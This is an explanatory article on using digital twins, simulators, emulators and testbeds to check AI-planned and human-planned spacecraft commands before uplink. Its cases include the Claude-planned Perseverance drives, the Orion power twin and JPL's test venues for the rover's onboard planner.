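# Digital twins as a safety check on AI and operator decisions in spaceflight

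## What a digital twin of a spacecraft is and what passing a test in it means

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system that takes in data from that system, predicts its behaviour and informs decisions about it. In spaceflight, the system may be a spacecraft, a rover or a crew habitat. Before acting on the real system, a mission team can run a plan written by people or an AI system in the twin and check the predicted temperatures, positions and battery charge. If a prediction falls outside the mission's limits, the team changes the plan. Teams can also use a twin to test autonomous software before it acts on board without waiting for instructions from Earth.

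Engineers disagree about what counts as a digital twin, and a plan can "pass" in one in several senses, some of which provide much more safety than others.

### Definitions and origin

*Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) gives a strict definition, written by an expert committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. A digital twin imitates the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, changes as data arrive from its physical counterpart, can predict, and informs decisions that have some value. The committee started from an earlier aerospace definition and made two additions. It required the ability to predict, because a model that only reproduces the data it already has cannot guide a decision about what to do next. It also made two-way interaction central, with data flowing from the system to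 the model and the model's results leading to changes in the system.

Other definitions are less strict. Terry Hill, who manages NASA's digital engineering programme, compared six of them in *End-to-End Example of a Digital Twin* (2024) and found only two features common to all: a virtual representation and an exchange of data with the real thing. For Hill, two-way data exchange is what distinguishes a twin from an ordinary engineering model. John Vickers, also of NASA, doubts that a twin even needs a physical counterpart. In *Digital Twins* (2025), he calls the question "debatable" and considers the usual requirement a limit on the field's development, partly because a purely virtual design can go through any number of versions. His position is reasonable for design work but less convincing for a check on commands, which depends on the condition of the vehicle that will receive them.

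Definitions also differ on the role of people. *The Digital Twin Landscape at the Crossroads of Predictive Maintenance, Machine Learning* (Kunzer, Berges and Dubrawski, 2022) describes a scheme that sorts models by how data move between the model and the object. In a "digital model", people transfer the data in both directions. In a "digital shadow", data flow automatically from the object to the model, but people carry the results back. Only a "digital twin" automates both directions. Under this scheme, most models used to check spacecraft commands would be shadows, because a person decides what to send. The National Academies allow a human in the loop, and their wording fits mission operations better.

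Many systems that spaceflight engineers call twins meet only part of the strict definition:

- The Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Digital Twins for Solar System Exploration* (2025) set out an "Exploration Twin" for planning a mission to Enceladus, a moon of Saturn. It covers the moon, the spacecraft, the instruments and the way the team would operate them. No such spacecraft yet exists to send data back.
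- NASA's LunaRecycle Challenge, a prize competition that Vickers describes, has a track for digital twins of systems that would recycle waste on the Moon. These too are models of designs.
- Engineers on NASA's Orion capsule built a twin of its electrical power system with over 9,000 components, which took ten months of modelling and eight of validation. In the evaluation that Hill describes, the power system's engineers received a hypothetical fault and explored the model to investigate it. The project's work also included a telemetry interface, but an exercise of that kind needs no live data from the capsule.

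For a safety check, it is more useful to ask whether the model receives data from the actual vehicle, and how old those data are, than whether it is called a digital twin. Kunzer and colleagues sensibly count data as "live" if they arrive soon enough for the feedback to be useful. A twin of a Mars rover can meet that standard with data that are hours old, as long as the next plan has not yet been sent.

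The term has been loose from the beginning. Michael Grieves presented the concept at the University of Michigan in 2002, on a slide that showed a real space, a virtual space and links between them in both directions. Grieves and Vickers (2017) recount in *Digital Twin* that he used other names for it until he adopted Vickers's phrase. Their definition covers a "potential or actual" product and distinguishes a twin prototype, which describes a design, from a twin instance, which stays linked to one specific item throughout its life. Only the twin instance comes close to the strict meaning of the term.

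The term emerged around 2010 from NASA's technology roadmaps, which described a highly realistic simulation that would mirror the life of a "flying twin" and forecast its health, remaining useful life and chance of mission success. NASA traces the idea to the simulators its engineers used after the Apollo 13 accident. In *The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles*, Glaessgen and Stargel (2012) argued for digital twins because they expected existing certification methods to fail for lighter vehicles under heavier loads and longer service. Those methods relied on statistics about materials, physical tests and the assumption that test conditions resemble operating conditions. Much of the early work under the new name dealt with the ageing of airframes and engines. Checking commands is different because the model has to predict how a whole vehicle will respond over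 the next hours or days.

### Simulators, emulators and testbeds

Mission teams use several other tools for trying things out on the ground, and people often confuse them with twins.

A simulator imitates a type of system and need not use data from any real example of it, so one training simulator can serve every capsule of the same design. This is a weakness, as Kapteyn and Willcox point out, because systems that share a design still differ in their materials, manufacture and operating histories. Many digital twins have a simulator at their core, but they differ from an ordinary simulator because data from one vehicle keep updating the values inside it.

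A software emulator reproduces the behaviour of a spacecraft's processor on an ordinary computer. Engineers run the spacecraft's flight software on it to see whether the software will accept a command and what it will do next. The emulator does not model the battery, wheels or soil, so engineers connect it to a simulator or a digital twin that does. Engineers call this software-in-the-loop testing if everything around the software is simulated, and hardware-in-the-loop testing if some of the parts are real.

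A testbed is a ground setup, built partly or wholly from real hardware, on which engineers try out commands and software. It might be a duplicate of the flight computer with spare motors attached, or a full-size copy of a rover in a yard of sand. Its main advantage is that real hardware's behavior doesn't depend on anyone having written the right equations. But a testbed sits in Earth's gravity and air, and its hardware has not aged the way the vehicle in flight has. Hill presents the twin as a cheaper alternative to such hardware, provided engineers already understand the system, its components and the physics well.

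### How a twin stays up to date

Sensors can measure only part of a spacecraft's physical state, which includes every crack, temperature and loose connector. *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox, 2020) starts its mathematical account from this limit. The twin therefore holds a much smaller "digital state", a set of numbers that matter for the decisions at hand, each with a range of uncertainty. Some of these numbers are states in the narrow sense, such as a battery's present charge. Others are parameters, such as the battery's total capacity, which engineers once treated as fixed but which drift as the vehicle ages.

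The update then runs as a loop:

1. The twin starts from its last estimate of the states and parameters, and from the commands that the vehicle has executed since.
2. It predicts the telemetry, that is, the measurements that the vehicle should be sending back about its own state.
3. Software compares this prediction with the telemetry that actually arrives. The gap between what the twin predicts and what the real system does is the model error, and telemetry reveals the part of it that the sensors can register.
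4. The software corrects the estimate so as to shrink the gap, and the loop begins again.

In the notation of Kapteyn and colleagues, the correction produces a probability distribution p(D_t | D_{t−1}, u_{t−1}, o_t). Here D_t is the digital state at time t, D_{t−1} the digital state one step earlier, u_{t−1} the last control input and o_t the new observation. A second distribution, p(Q_t | D_t), gives the quantities that the team cares about, such as the strain in a wing. Because both are distributions, the uncertainty in the estimate carries through to the prediction. A simpler rule conveys the idea for a single number:

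new estimate = old estimate + K × (value that the measurement implies − old estimate)

The weight K lies between 0 and 1. Engineers set it low when the sensor is noisy and high when they trust the sensor more than the model.

Kapteyn and colleagues tried their method on a small drone. The digital state held the drone's geometry, a stiffness factor for its material, damping coefficients, measures of structural health, and added masses representing equipment missing from the structural model. The team calibrated these values in experiments on the real aircraft, then ran a synthetic case in which the drone was damaged in flight and the twin updated itself from sensor data. The calibration is evidence about a physical vehicle, but the synthetic case shows only that the method works for damage the model can represent.

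### A worked example

Suppose a rover's battery held 100 ampere-hours when new, and a flight rule forbids discharging it by more than 50%. A plan draws 48 ampere-hours from a full charge. The twin still uses the original capacity, so it predicts a 48% discharge and the plan passes. But the real battery's capacity has faded to 90 ampere-hours, so the same plan would discharge it by about 53% (48/90) and break the rule.

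The verdict changes at a capacity of 96 ampere-hours, since 48 is half of 96. An estimate just over 4% too high would therefore let an unsafe plan pass. Exceeding this kind of limit once would probably do no more than shorten the battery's life somewhat, but the same arithmetic applies to limits that protect the vehicle itself.

The update loop could have caught the error. Suppose that earlier in the week the rover drew 27 ampere-hours from a full charge. The twin predicts a discharge of 27%, but the voltage in the telemetry corresponds to 30%, which implies a capacity of 27/0.30, or 90 ampere-hours. If K is 1, the twin adopts 90 as its new estimate and the plan fails. If K is one half, the estimate becomes 95, the predicted discharge is 50.5%, and the plan narrowly fails. If K is one quarter, the estimate becomes 97.5, the predicted discharge is 49.2%, and the plan passes. The plan and the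 telemetry are the same in all three cases, so the result depends on K, which reflects how much the engineers trusted one voltage reading.

A single number also doesn't show the risk of breaking a limit. If the twin represented the capacity as a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the chance of a true capacity below 96 would be about 21%. A reviewer who reads "one chance in five of breaking the limit" will probably decide differently from one who reads "48%, within limits". The National Academies therefore want a twin's output to include the level of confidence in each prediction.

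The example also shows the difference between three terms that engineers use when they judge a model. Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. For a computer model, the National Academies define it as checking that the program correctly solves the model's equations. The rover's twin passes verification because 48 divided by 100 is 0.48. Validation means checking the model against reality for its intended use, and the twin fails this check. Fidelity is how closely the model's behaviour matches the real system's for a stated purpose. A twin that reproduces every bolt of the rover in three dimensions may still have low fidelity for a question about power.

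Validation also covers only a limited range of conditions, called the validation domain. If engineers have compared the twin with real discharges only as deep as 30%, they have to extrapolate to 50%. Validation can also become outdated. The National Academies warn that a physical system may, over its lifetime, enter states far from the scenarios engineers had in mind when they first verified the model, and that changes in the system, its sensors or the model may call for continual validation.

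### From proposal to command

Testing a plan in the twin is one step in a longer process. A planner, which may be an engineer or an AI system, proposes a sequence of commands, and ground software checks their form. The team then sets the twin to its latest estimate of the vehicle's state and runs the sequence, and software compares the predicted temperatures, charge and motion with the flight rules. Engineers review the result and approve, amend or reject the plan. If they approve it, the commands are sent to the vehicle, a step called the uplink. The vehicle executes the commands and returns telemetry, which is used to correct the twin before the next plan.

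The National Academies describe twins that act on the physical system directly, twins that support a human who decides, and teams in which human and twin share the decision. A human reviewer adds protection only if they can notice a problem that the twin's output does not show. In the battery example, the reviewers see a predicted discharge of 48% and have no reason to object unless someone remembers how old the battery is.

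Distance makes the check before uplink much more important. Radio signals take a little over a second to reach the Moon and about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. With that delay, nobody on Earth can steer a Mars rover around a rock that has just come into view.

Suppose the rover in the example draws 12 ampere-hours every hour, so the plan lasts four hours, and a signal takes 15 minutes each way. The battery crosses the 50% limit after 3 hours and 45 minutes, and the telemetry showing this reaches Earth just as the plan ends. A command to stop, even if sent immediately, reaches the rover 15 minutes after that. Missions far from Earth also spend long periods out of contact, and the team then learns what happened only when the next pass begins. Software on board can react without this delay, but only to conditions its designers gave it the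 means to detect, so the last chance to prevent any other mistake is before the uplink.

### What a pass can mean

When a team reports that a plan has passed, it may be making any of three claims.

The least that passing a test can show is that the commands are well formed. Each command exists, its values are in the permitted range, and the commands are in an order the flight software will accept. A rule-checking program or an emulator can verify this, and the result does not depend on the state of the battery. This check catches typing errors and many of the mistakes a language model makes when it invents a command, but it can still pass a plan that would drive a rover off a ledge.

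A stronger claim is that the predicted outcome is safe, meaning that the vehicle can execute the plan without breaking any limit. Most people want this assurance from a twin, but it always depends on the model being accurate enough for the plan, the estimate of the vehicle's state being current, and the surroundings matching those in the model. In the battery example, the commands were well formed, but the prediction of a safe outcome was wrong because one parameter was out of date.

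The strongest claim is about the planner rather than its individual plans. If a thousand plans from an AI system all pass in the twin, a team may conclude that it can trust the system to write the next one, perhaps with less review. That inference requires the thousand cases to resemble future ones, including off-nominal cases, which fall outside the mission's planned or normal conditions. It is hardest to justify for learned systems, such as neural networks or language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data, because engineers cannot read their rules off the code and see where those rules would stop applying.

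Model error matters more when a planner aims to fit as much science as possible under the 50% limit. Such a planner will tend to propose plans that use 48 or 49% in the twin, where a small error is enough to turn a pass into a violation. A planner that leaves a wide margin could pass the same number of tests and be much safer on the real rover, so a count of passes does not distinguish the two.

Grieves and Vickers hoped that twins would help with this larger task. They were mainly concerned with behaviour that is both undesirable and unpredicted. They observed that a virtual rocket can explode on a virtual launch pad at almost no cost, so engineers can explore far more conditions than physical tests allow. But they conceded that a complex system has too many combinations to explore them all in the time available.

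### Three views of what makes a decision safe

Hardly anyone in the field proposes to do without simulation, but people disagree about which evidence should count most before a plan or a piece of software acts on a vehicle. Some would rely mainly on the twin and run every plan there under many conditions, because no other method can examine so many cases before the uplink. Others would rely mainly on real hardware, on the ground and in flight, because a model contains only the physics that somebody put into it. A third group wants mathematical proofs about the software together with run-time assurance, in which a simple, separately checked monitor overrides a complex controller before the controller breaks a stated limit, so that safety does not depend on having predicted every situation. These groups disagree about whether a twin is accurate in the unusual conditions in which accidents happen,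 and about how much any number of simulated runs can prove about a learned system. They also disagree about whether the twin of a habitat can stay accurate far from Earth, where repairs, wear and the crew keep changing the habitat, and about whether human reviewers catch the errors that the twin misses.

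## The case for running every plan in the twin before it is sent

### Apollo 13

In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon. The crew shut down the command module to save the batteries it would need for re-entry, and used the lunar module as a lifeboat for most of the journey home. Nobody had planned for restarting a cold command module in mid-flight on battery power alone. Flight controllers in Houston wrote a new power-up procedure in about three days, while astronauts on the ground, including Ken Mattingly, tested the steps in a command module simulator. Turning on too much equipment too early could have drained the batteries before splashdown. The crew didn't have enough charge to rehearse the procedure, but it worked the one time they used it.

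The episode is a famous example of trying a plan on a model first. People on the ground could get the sequence wrong and start again without doing any harm. But after days without heating, water had condensed on the command module's panels, and the astronauts worried about short circuits. Engineers could use a simulator in a heated building to work out the order of the steps and the load on the batteries, but not to find out what moisture would do behind the panels.

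NASA traces the digital twin to these simulators, but it is debatable whether they were digital twins. Engineers set them up to match the condition of the damaged spacecraft, and the results changed what the crew did. But the simulators were training equipment for Apollo command modules in general, with physical cockpits and real switches. People also carried the data both ways between the spacecraft and the simulators, so the simulators would count only as a "digital model" under the scheme that Kunzer and colleagues describe. The National Academies' definition fits them better because it allows a human in the loop.

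### Cost, repetition and faults

The first reason to test every plan in a twin is that, once the twin exists, another run uses only computer time and a mistake damages nothing. Engineers can repeat a run exactly, change one value and see what difference it makes. They can also disable a working sensor hundreds of times to see how the software responds, which no team would do on a rover on Mars. Hill adds that a twin can run faster than real time, so a team can see the end of a long plan well before the vehicle would reach it.

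Suppose a rover has 40 components that might fail, and its team wants to know what happens if any one of them fails at any of 50 moments in a four-hour plan. Testing every case would take 2,000 runs. A hardware testbed working in real time would need 8,000 hours, or about 11 months of continuous use. One hundred copies of a software simulation, each running ten times faster than real time, would need 8 hours.

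Testing a plan against two failures takes many more runs. Forty components form 780 pairs, and if each failure in a pair can come at any of the 50 moments, the number of runs rises to 1.95 million. The same 100 copies would then need about 325 days. Even with a twin, engineers must choose which cases to run, as Grieves and Vickers conceded, but they can run many more than they could with hardware.

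Running every plan in the twin can be worthwhile even though its model may be wrong, because the alternative is often to send the plan after human inspection alone. Suppose reviewers let through one unsafe plan in every hundred, and the twin catches 70% of those. The rate then falls to three in a thousand, and the check takes some computing. This assumes that reviewers inspect plans as carefully as before, which they may not do if they know a plan has already passed in the twin.

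### The AI-planned drives on Mars

The best-publicised recent case is a pair of drives by NASA's Perseverance rover along the rim of Jezero Crater, covering 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, planned both drives. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover for NASA, describes them in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) as the first drives on another world planned by AI.

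Rover routes follow waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. For 28 years human drivers had studied terrain images and data and placed the waypoints themselves, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The drive on 10 December took two and a half hours, and the rover had to complete it without help from Earth because of the signal delay.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives more detail than JPL does about how the model worked. Together, the two accounts describe this process:

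1. JPL's engineers collected data and lessons from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
2. Claude analysed images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, together with slope data from digital elevation models. It picked out bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path, then criticised its own route and revised the waypoints.
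4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based language that engineers first developed for the earlier Mars Exploration Rovers.
5. JPL's engineers ran the drive commands through a digital twin of the rover and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables.
6. Engineers also reviewed the route and made some changes, and the team sent the plans to Mars.

Neither account makes clear whether the engineers edited the route before or after the last run in the twin. A change made after that run would have reached the rover untested.

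Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in saying that the plans needed "only minor changes", but it does describe one of those changes. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The rover's drivers had ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, that showed the ripples more clearly. They split that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

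HiRISE sees the ground at roughly 30 centimetres per pixel, so a small ripple may cover only a pixel or two. Sand is also a serious hazard. As Anthropic recalls, the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. Claude may have reasoned well about the images it had, but they left out something the drivers considered important enough to act on. JPL writes that the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on", which is hard to reconcile with this example. JPL's description of a route made "without the input of human route planners" can apply only to the first draft.

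Anthropic also reports that the engineers expect this method to halve their route-planning time and make the drives more consistent. It gives no hours for either method, so nobody outside the project can check the estimate. If the estimate is right, it strengthens the case for an automatic check, because a team that writes plans twice as fast has twice as many to test. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the Perseverance team, hopes that such tools will support drives of a kilometre or more with less work for the operators. At ten metres per segment, a one-kilometre route has 100 segments, and an operator who has to check each one saves little time.

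### What the check on the drives covered

Accounts of how much assurance the twin provides differ, and JPL's is the narrowest. Its engineers used the twin to make sure the AI's instructions were "fully compatible with the rover's flight software", so on this reading a pass meant only that the commands were well formed.

Anthropic claims more than JPL does. It says the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route, which amounts to predicting a safe outcome. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* (Kuthunur, 2026) reports that the team confirmed the rover could carry out the plan safely, and attributes this to NASA's statement, although JPL's wording is more limited. ScienceAlert describes the twin as a physical copy of the rover kept in JPL's Mars Yard, but JPL calls its twin a "virtual replica", so ScienceAlert probably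 confused two different tools.

The narrow claim is still valuable, particularly because Rover Markup Language is specialised and has far fewer public examples than ordinary programming languages. The result of a test against the flight software's requirements does not depend on how convincing the plan looks or on whether a person or an AI system wrote the commands.

The figure of 500,000 variables indicates how much of the rover's predicted behaviour the engineers could examine, but many of those variables can depend on the same few assumptions about the ground. If the model assumes the sand is firmer than it is, the predicted wheel slip, motor current, power use and arrival time will all be wrong. JPL does not report what limits the variables had to meet, how many runs the team made or how closely the predictions matched the telemetry from the two drives. The comparison with telemetry would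 be the most useful, because it would show the model's error on a real route.

The safe drives are weak evidence that the twin catches bad plans. A sound route should lead to a safe drive even if the twin approves everything. The rover's onboard planner, which steers around obstacles between waypoints, also contributed to the result. To show that the check prevents accidents, JPL would have to publish cases in which the twin rejected a plan and explain what was wrong with it. The demonstration does show that a team can fit an AI planner into an existing process without skipping the checks that human-written plans go through, which was a sensible aim for a first attempt.

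### Surface Simulation

JPL's release does not name the twin. JPL has a tool that performs a similar task, called Surface Simulation, or SSim. It is part of RSVP, the main set of tools for operating Perseverance, described in JPL's *Mars 2020 RSVP (Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform)* (2025). SSim would fit Anthropic's description of a simulation used daily on the mission. But JPL does not call SSim a digital twin or identify it as the model behind the December check, so the twin may be a different tool.

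RSVP's ArmSketch and MobSketch tools automatically generate command sequences for the rover. SSim then uses flight software to predict how the rover will respond to them in a simulated reconstruction of its Martian surroundings. Operators can compare the predicted response with the one they wanted and change the sequence before sending it.

The main strength of this design is that the twin runs the rover's flight software. Engineers could instead write a separate program that imitates the rover's behaviour, but they might misread a rule or forget to update the imitation when the flight software changes. Suppose the flight software stops a drive when the rover tilts by more than 20 degrees, but the imitation sets the limit at 25. A route across a 22-degree slope would then pass the check on Earth, but the rover would stop partway along it on Mars. Running the flight software itself prevents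 this kind of error, provided its version and settings match those on the rover.

Running a plan in the twin does not catch errors in the reconstructed scene. If the reconstruction shows a 17-degree slope where the real one is 22 degrees, the flight software will respond correctly to the simulated slope, but the prediction will not match the real drive. The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends on the images behind the reconstruction and on how the model treats the contact between wheels and soil. A scene built only from orbital images would miss the same hazards as a planner that has seen only orbital images, so the twin could confirm a route as safe when it is not.

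### Emulating the flight computer

NASA's JSTAR group builds what it calls software digital twins to test flight software, often long before launch. According to NASA's *JSTAR Digital Twins*, the group emulates the flight computer's hardware, simulates the sensors and actuators, and connects the mission's unmodified ground software. The twin of the whole flight system then fits on a laptop or a cloud server.

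The spacecraft's software runs in this set-up exactly as its developers delivered it. Programmers normally translate their code into binary instructions for one type of processor, and a laptop cannot execute instructions meant for a different chip. The emulator reads each instruction and reproduces its effect on an imitation of the chip's memory and registers, the processor's small storage cells. When the software reads a sensor, a simulator supplies the value. When it commands a thruster to fire, the simulator calculates the resulting motion and updates the next sensor reading. Engineers therefore test the same file that will later fly, without rebuilding it for a desktop computer.

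This arrangement makes it easy to introduce faults. The engineers can change a value in the emulated memory at a chosen moment, as radiation might, and see whether the software detects the change. NASA lists many tests of this kind, including faults on the data bus that connects the spacecraft's units, corrupted time signals, memory errors, and failures meant to trigger a switch to backup equipment. The group has also examined what happens when software tries to use an invalid memory address, a common programming mistake that can crash a computer.

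Engineers can create some of these faults on real hardware too, but the faults take longer to set up, are hard to time precisely and may damage scarce equipment. In an emulator, an engineer can save the state just before a failure, return to it and replay the same fault with a corrected program. Several teams can also work in parallel, each with its own emulated flight computer, even though the mission may own only two or three real ones.

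JSTAR has built such models for the James Webb Space Telescope, Europa Clipper, the Psyche asteroid mission, the Space Launch System rocket and the International Space Station, among others. NASA says that on one project, testers discovered early on that the flight software was writing to registers meant to be read-only. On a satellite built in-house, the team finished validating the flight software before environmental testing, in which engineers shake, heat and cool the assembled spacecraft. These results are useful, but they come from a page promoting the service. NASA does not report how many faults the twins found, how many of those a hardware test would have found anyway, or how many faults the twins missed.

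In *A Digital Twin Approach for Spacecraft On-Board Software Development and Testing*, Colagrossi, Silvestrini and colleagues (2026) describe a similar approach, an "electronic digital twin" that runs in real time and lets engineers inject failures while they watch the control algorithms and the logic that switches a spacecraft between operating modes. They argue that it reduces the need for extensive hardware-in-the-loop testing. This goal is more modest and more credible than replacing such tests, because an emulator includes only the chip behaviour its developers knew about.

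Engineers use models of this kind to test whether the software works as intended, in normal operation and under faults. A team checking tomorrow's plan for a spacecraft in flight also needs to know the spacecraft's current state.

### A satellite twin for daily operations

Scott, Belcheva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twin for Satellite Operations* that operators have long tested manoeuvres and command sequences in high-fidelity simulators, but specialists had to configure each run. EnduroSat, a Bulgarian satellite manufacturer, designed its twin to reduce that work. The twin automatically loads the satellite's current state and planned operations from EnduroSat's mission control software, and it can run several scenarios in parallel.

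Testing a plan in the twin is useful after a collision warning, for example, when operators may have only hours to interrupt the satellite's work, turn it, fire a thruster and return to normal. Turning the satellite may point its solar panels away from the Sun, which reduces its power supply and changes its temperatures, and may point an antenna away from the ground station. Steps that are harmless alone can together drain the battery. EnduroSat's system can start the relevant simulations by itself when a warning arrives or when telemetry leaves its permitted range, so operators do not have to spend the first hour setting up the test.

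The twin's model of the onboard computer reproduces the satellite's operating modes and its routines for detecting and recovering from faults. It includes an interpreter for MicroPython, a compact version of the Python programming language, so operators can test their scripts directly. Other models cover attitude control, radio links, propulsion and power. The power model includes the gradual ageing of the battery, which is what went wrong in the earlier rover example. The modelled ageing still has to match that of the battery in orbit. The propulsion model includes the unwanted turning force produced when a thruster does not fire quite as expected.

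Scott and colleagues model only the interactions that matter most for the satellite's operational performance, and they are unusually open about what they leave out. Their twin models the relative effect of a manoeuvre, but separate flight dynamics software predicts the orbit to high precision. The team leaves the detailed mechanical, electrical and thermal behaviour of each part to specialist design tools so that the simulation stays fast. The company uses another tool for full validation of the flight software.

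Leaving out detail is good engineering, because a fuller model would probably be too slow to use during a collision warning. As Hill reminds his audience, "you can't model the universe" with a digital twin. But each omission also removes a class of failures from the test. If an overheated connector inside one unit could end the mission, a twin without that connector will not catch a plan that overheats it. A team that relies on such a twin needs a written record of what the twin leaves out and another check for each omission that could be dangerous.

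Scott and colleagues also admit that their framework has no simple way to include equipment from other manufacturers. The company can model its own components well because it designs and tests them, but it may have little more than a data sheet for a part bought elsewhere. The paper explains how the twin should help operators but does not compare the twin's predictions with what a satellite later did, so it provides better support for the design than for any claim about accuracy.

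### The Orion power twin

The twin of the electrical power system on NASA's Orion capsule addressed a different problem. Pierce, Heeren and Hill explain in *Orion SysML Model, Digital Twin, and Lessons Learned for Artemis I* that by 2015 Orion's chief engineer had recognised that NASA did not understand the design of Orion's subsystems well enough to support the Artemis I flight in the usual way. The programme had no complete set of diagrams like the ones controllers had used for the Space Shuttle. To find which switch supplied power to a faulty piece of equipment, an engineer had to look up the equipment in a list, consult a database of connections, find the right circuit diagram and follow the wires through several sets of drawings, often more than once.

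In an 18-month pilot project, the team brought this information together in SysML, a language for describing systems in diagrams that a computer can run as a simulation. One full-time modeller built most of the core in five months. The model had at least 9,000 components, built from about 600 reusable definitions, and over 4,500 connections between components. An engineer could follow a power line from source to load by clicking through the diagrams in a web browser.

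In the "Problem Statement" of their slides, Hill and his colleagues give a reason for starting the project, stating that digital modelling can cut the time needed to answer a question by days and the staff needed by a factor of ten. By the end of the paper, Pierce and colleagues present a larger saving as a result, with the time to answer critical questions falling by "orders of magnitude". Their evaluation does not support this. After working through the hypothetical faults, the power system's engineers answered a short set of interview questions and found the tool powerful and approachable, but the paper reports no timings with or without the twin. The closest evidence is a comment in the project's conference slides (Pierce, Heeren and Hill, 2023) that the tool was "way faster" than finding a schematic in PDFs. That is plausible for a good set of linked diagrams, but it describes how quickly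 engineers find information, which has little to do with a simulation's accuracy.

The team also validated the model only against the official design and the hardware configuration, using scripts where a computer could read the source documents and expert reviews where it could not. This is much closer to verification than to a comparison with the capsule's behaviour in flight. The team looked into a live link to Orion's telemetry but dropped it for lack of time and resources, and designed the twin to accept batches of telemetry files instead. Because the twin was a pilot, nobody had to certify it for flight support.

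Running the model as a simulation caused further difficulties. In the model, the power bus gives each load a voltage, and the load returns the current it needs. Suppose a load needs 1,200 watts from a 120-volt supply with a resistance of 0.1 ohms. It first draws 10 amperes, which lowers the voltage to 119. At 119 volts it needs 10.08 amperes, which lowers the voltage slightly more, and after a few more rounds the voltage settles at about 118.99. Pierce and colleagues found that in a large model the values in such loops could also grow without limit or swing back and forth. They solved the problem by grouping equations or damping the changes between rounds. A team that uses a simulation as a safety check has to know about this behaviour, because a strange voltage may come from how the program solves its equations, not from the spacecraft.

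The project's most concrete safety result was the discovery of errors in the official design documents. The team found them because building the model required it to connect every part to every other. One document listed solar panel data in mismatched columns. Pages of the wiring checks gave conflicting pin connections, some signals had names copied from another context, and others were labeled "ground" on both the power and the return side. Any of these mistakes could have misled an engineer using the documents during an emergency. In 2023, Pierce and colleagues still listed certification for Artemis II and integration with Orion's mission systems as future work.

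## The case for checking the twin against real hardware

Pierce and colleagues validated the Orion power twin against design documents, but a model can match every document and still behave differently from the capsule. Engineers who rely mainly on hardware regard a twin as one stage of testing. It helps a team find mistakes early, but its predictions are trustworthy only to the extent that someone has compared them with a real machine.

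Ahmed, Bates and colleagues (2025) argue in *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying* that a digital twin cannot fully capture the imperfections of flight hardware in space. In their view, hardware tests show both how the software performs on real equipment and how accurate the twin is. More runs in the same twin cannot show how accurate it is, because every run repeats the same modelling errors.

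### Perseverance's onboard planner

JPL's test campaign for the Perseverance rover's onboard planner is an unusually well-documented example. The planner has controlled the rover's daily schedule since October 2023. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) calls it a "search-based AI system", which is fair in an older sense of "AI". Because the planner is a scheduling algorithm with rules written by engineers, not a learned system, its record is only indirect evidence about neural networks or language models.

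Earlier Mars rovers followed a master sequence that fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. Operators had to leave generous margins, and the rover often sat idle when an activity ended early. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took, on average, 28% less time than planned.

Operators send the onboard planner a list of activities with priorities, permitted time windows, dependencies and battery limits. The planner takes the activities in order of priority, schedules each at a time that satisfies the constraints, and never revises an earlier choice. This may not give the best schedule, but it saves computing time on a 133 MHz processor that also runs the rest of the flight software. A second program starts an activity early if the rover is ready, or delays it if, for example, a motor is still too cold. When events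 differ enough from the schedule, the planner makes a new one.

The planner also decides when the rover sleeps, wakes and heats its equipment, so a bad decision could drain the battery or leave a device too cold to use. JPL had to show that the rover would stay safe while software changed the schedule with nobody watching.

### The four test venues

JPL tested the planner in four venues, which Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, compare part by part:

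| Part of the rover | Plansim | WSTS (Work Station Test Set) | MSTB (Mission System Testbed) | VSTB (Vehicle System Testbed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner software | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Other flight software | Simulated | Real | Real | Real |
| Flight computer | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Battery | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Thermal behaviour | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
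| Mechanisms | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Instruments | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real |

Plansim and WSTS are closer to simulators than to digital twins, although engineers could set them up with conditions recorded on Mars. They have the same problem as a twin, because a pass in either depends on models of the battery, the heaters and everything else that is not software.

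From left to right in the table, fidelity increases and speed falls. Engineers used Plansim to draft and correct test cases quickly, then ran most of the formal tests in WSTS, which several people could use at once. Reich and Chien put the speed of WSTS at eight times real time, and it can skip idle periods. If each of the campaign's 182 test cases covered one sol, a Martian day of about 24.7 hours, a real-time testbed would need 187 days to run them all, while ten copies of WSTS would need a little over two days.

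The MSTB has two real flight computers but no motors. Engineers used it when the result depended on the computer itself, as in tests of how long the planner takes to produce a schedule. The designers wanted a schedule within about 30 seconds, and a run on a fast workstation doesn't reliably show whether the rover's much slower processor can meet that target. Engineers also used the MSTB for some heating tests, because a separate electronic unit takes over the heaters when the main computer sleeps.

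The VSTB, named OPTIMISM, is a full-size copy of the Perseverance rover. JPL's *Twin of NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Begins Terrain Tests* (2021) describes it driving among boulders in the Mars Yard, drilling rock and, after an upgrade, sealing the cores in tubes. The "T" in OPTIMISM stands for "Twin", which may be why ScienceAlert confused it with the virtual replica. In one test, engineers had it drill while parked on a slope. They worried that it would slip backwards and trap the drill, but it took the core successfully. They could test this without first modelling how the wheels grip a slope while the drill pushes against the rock.

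### From countless outcomes to 182 tests

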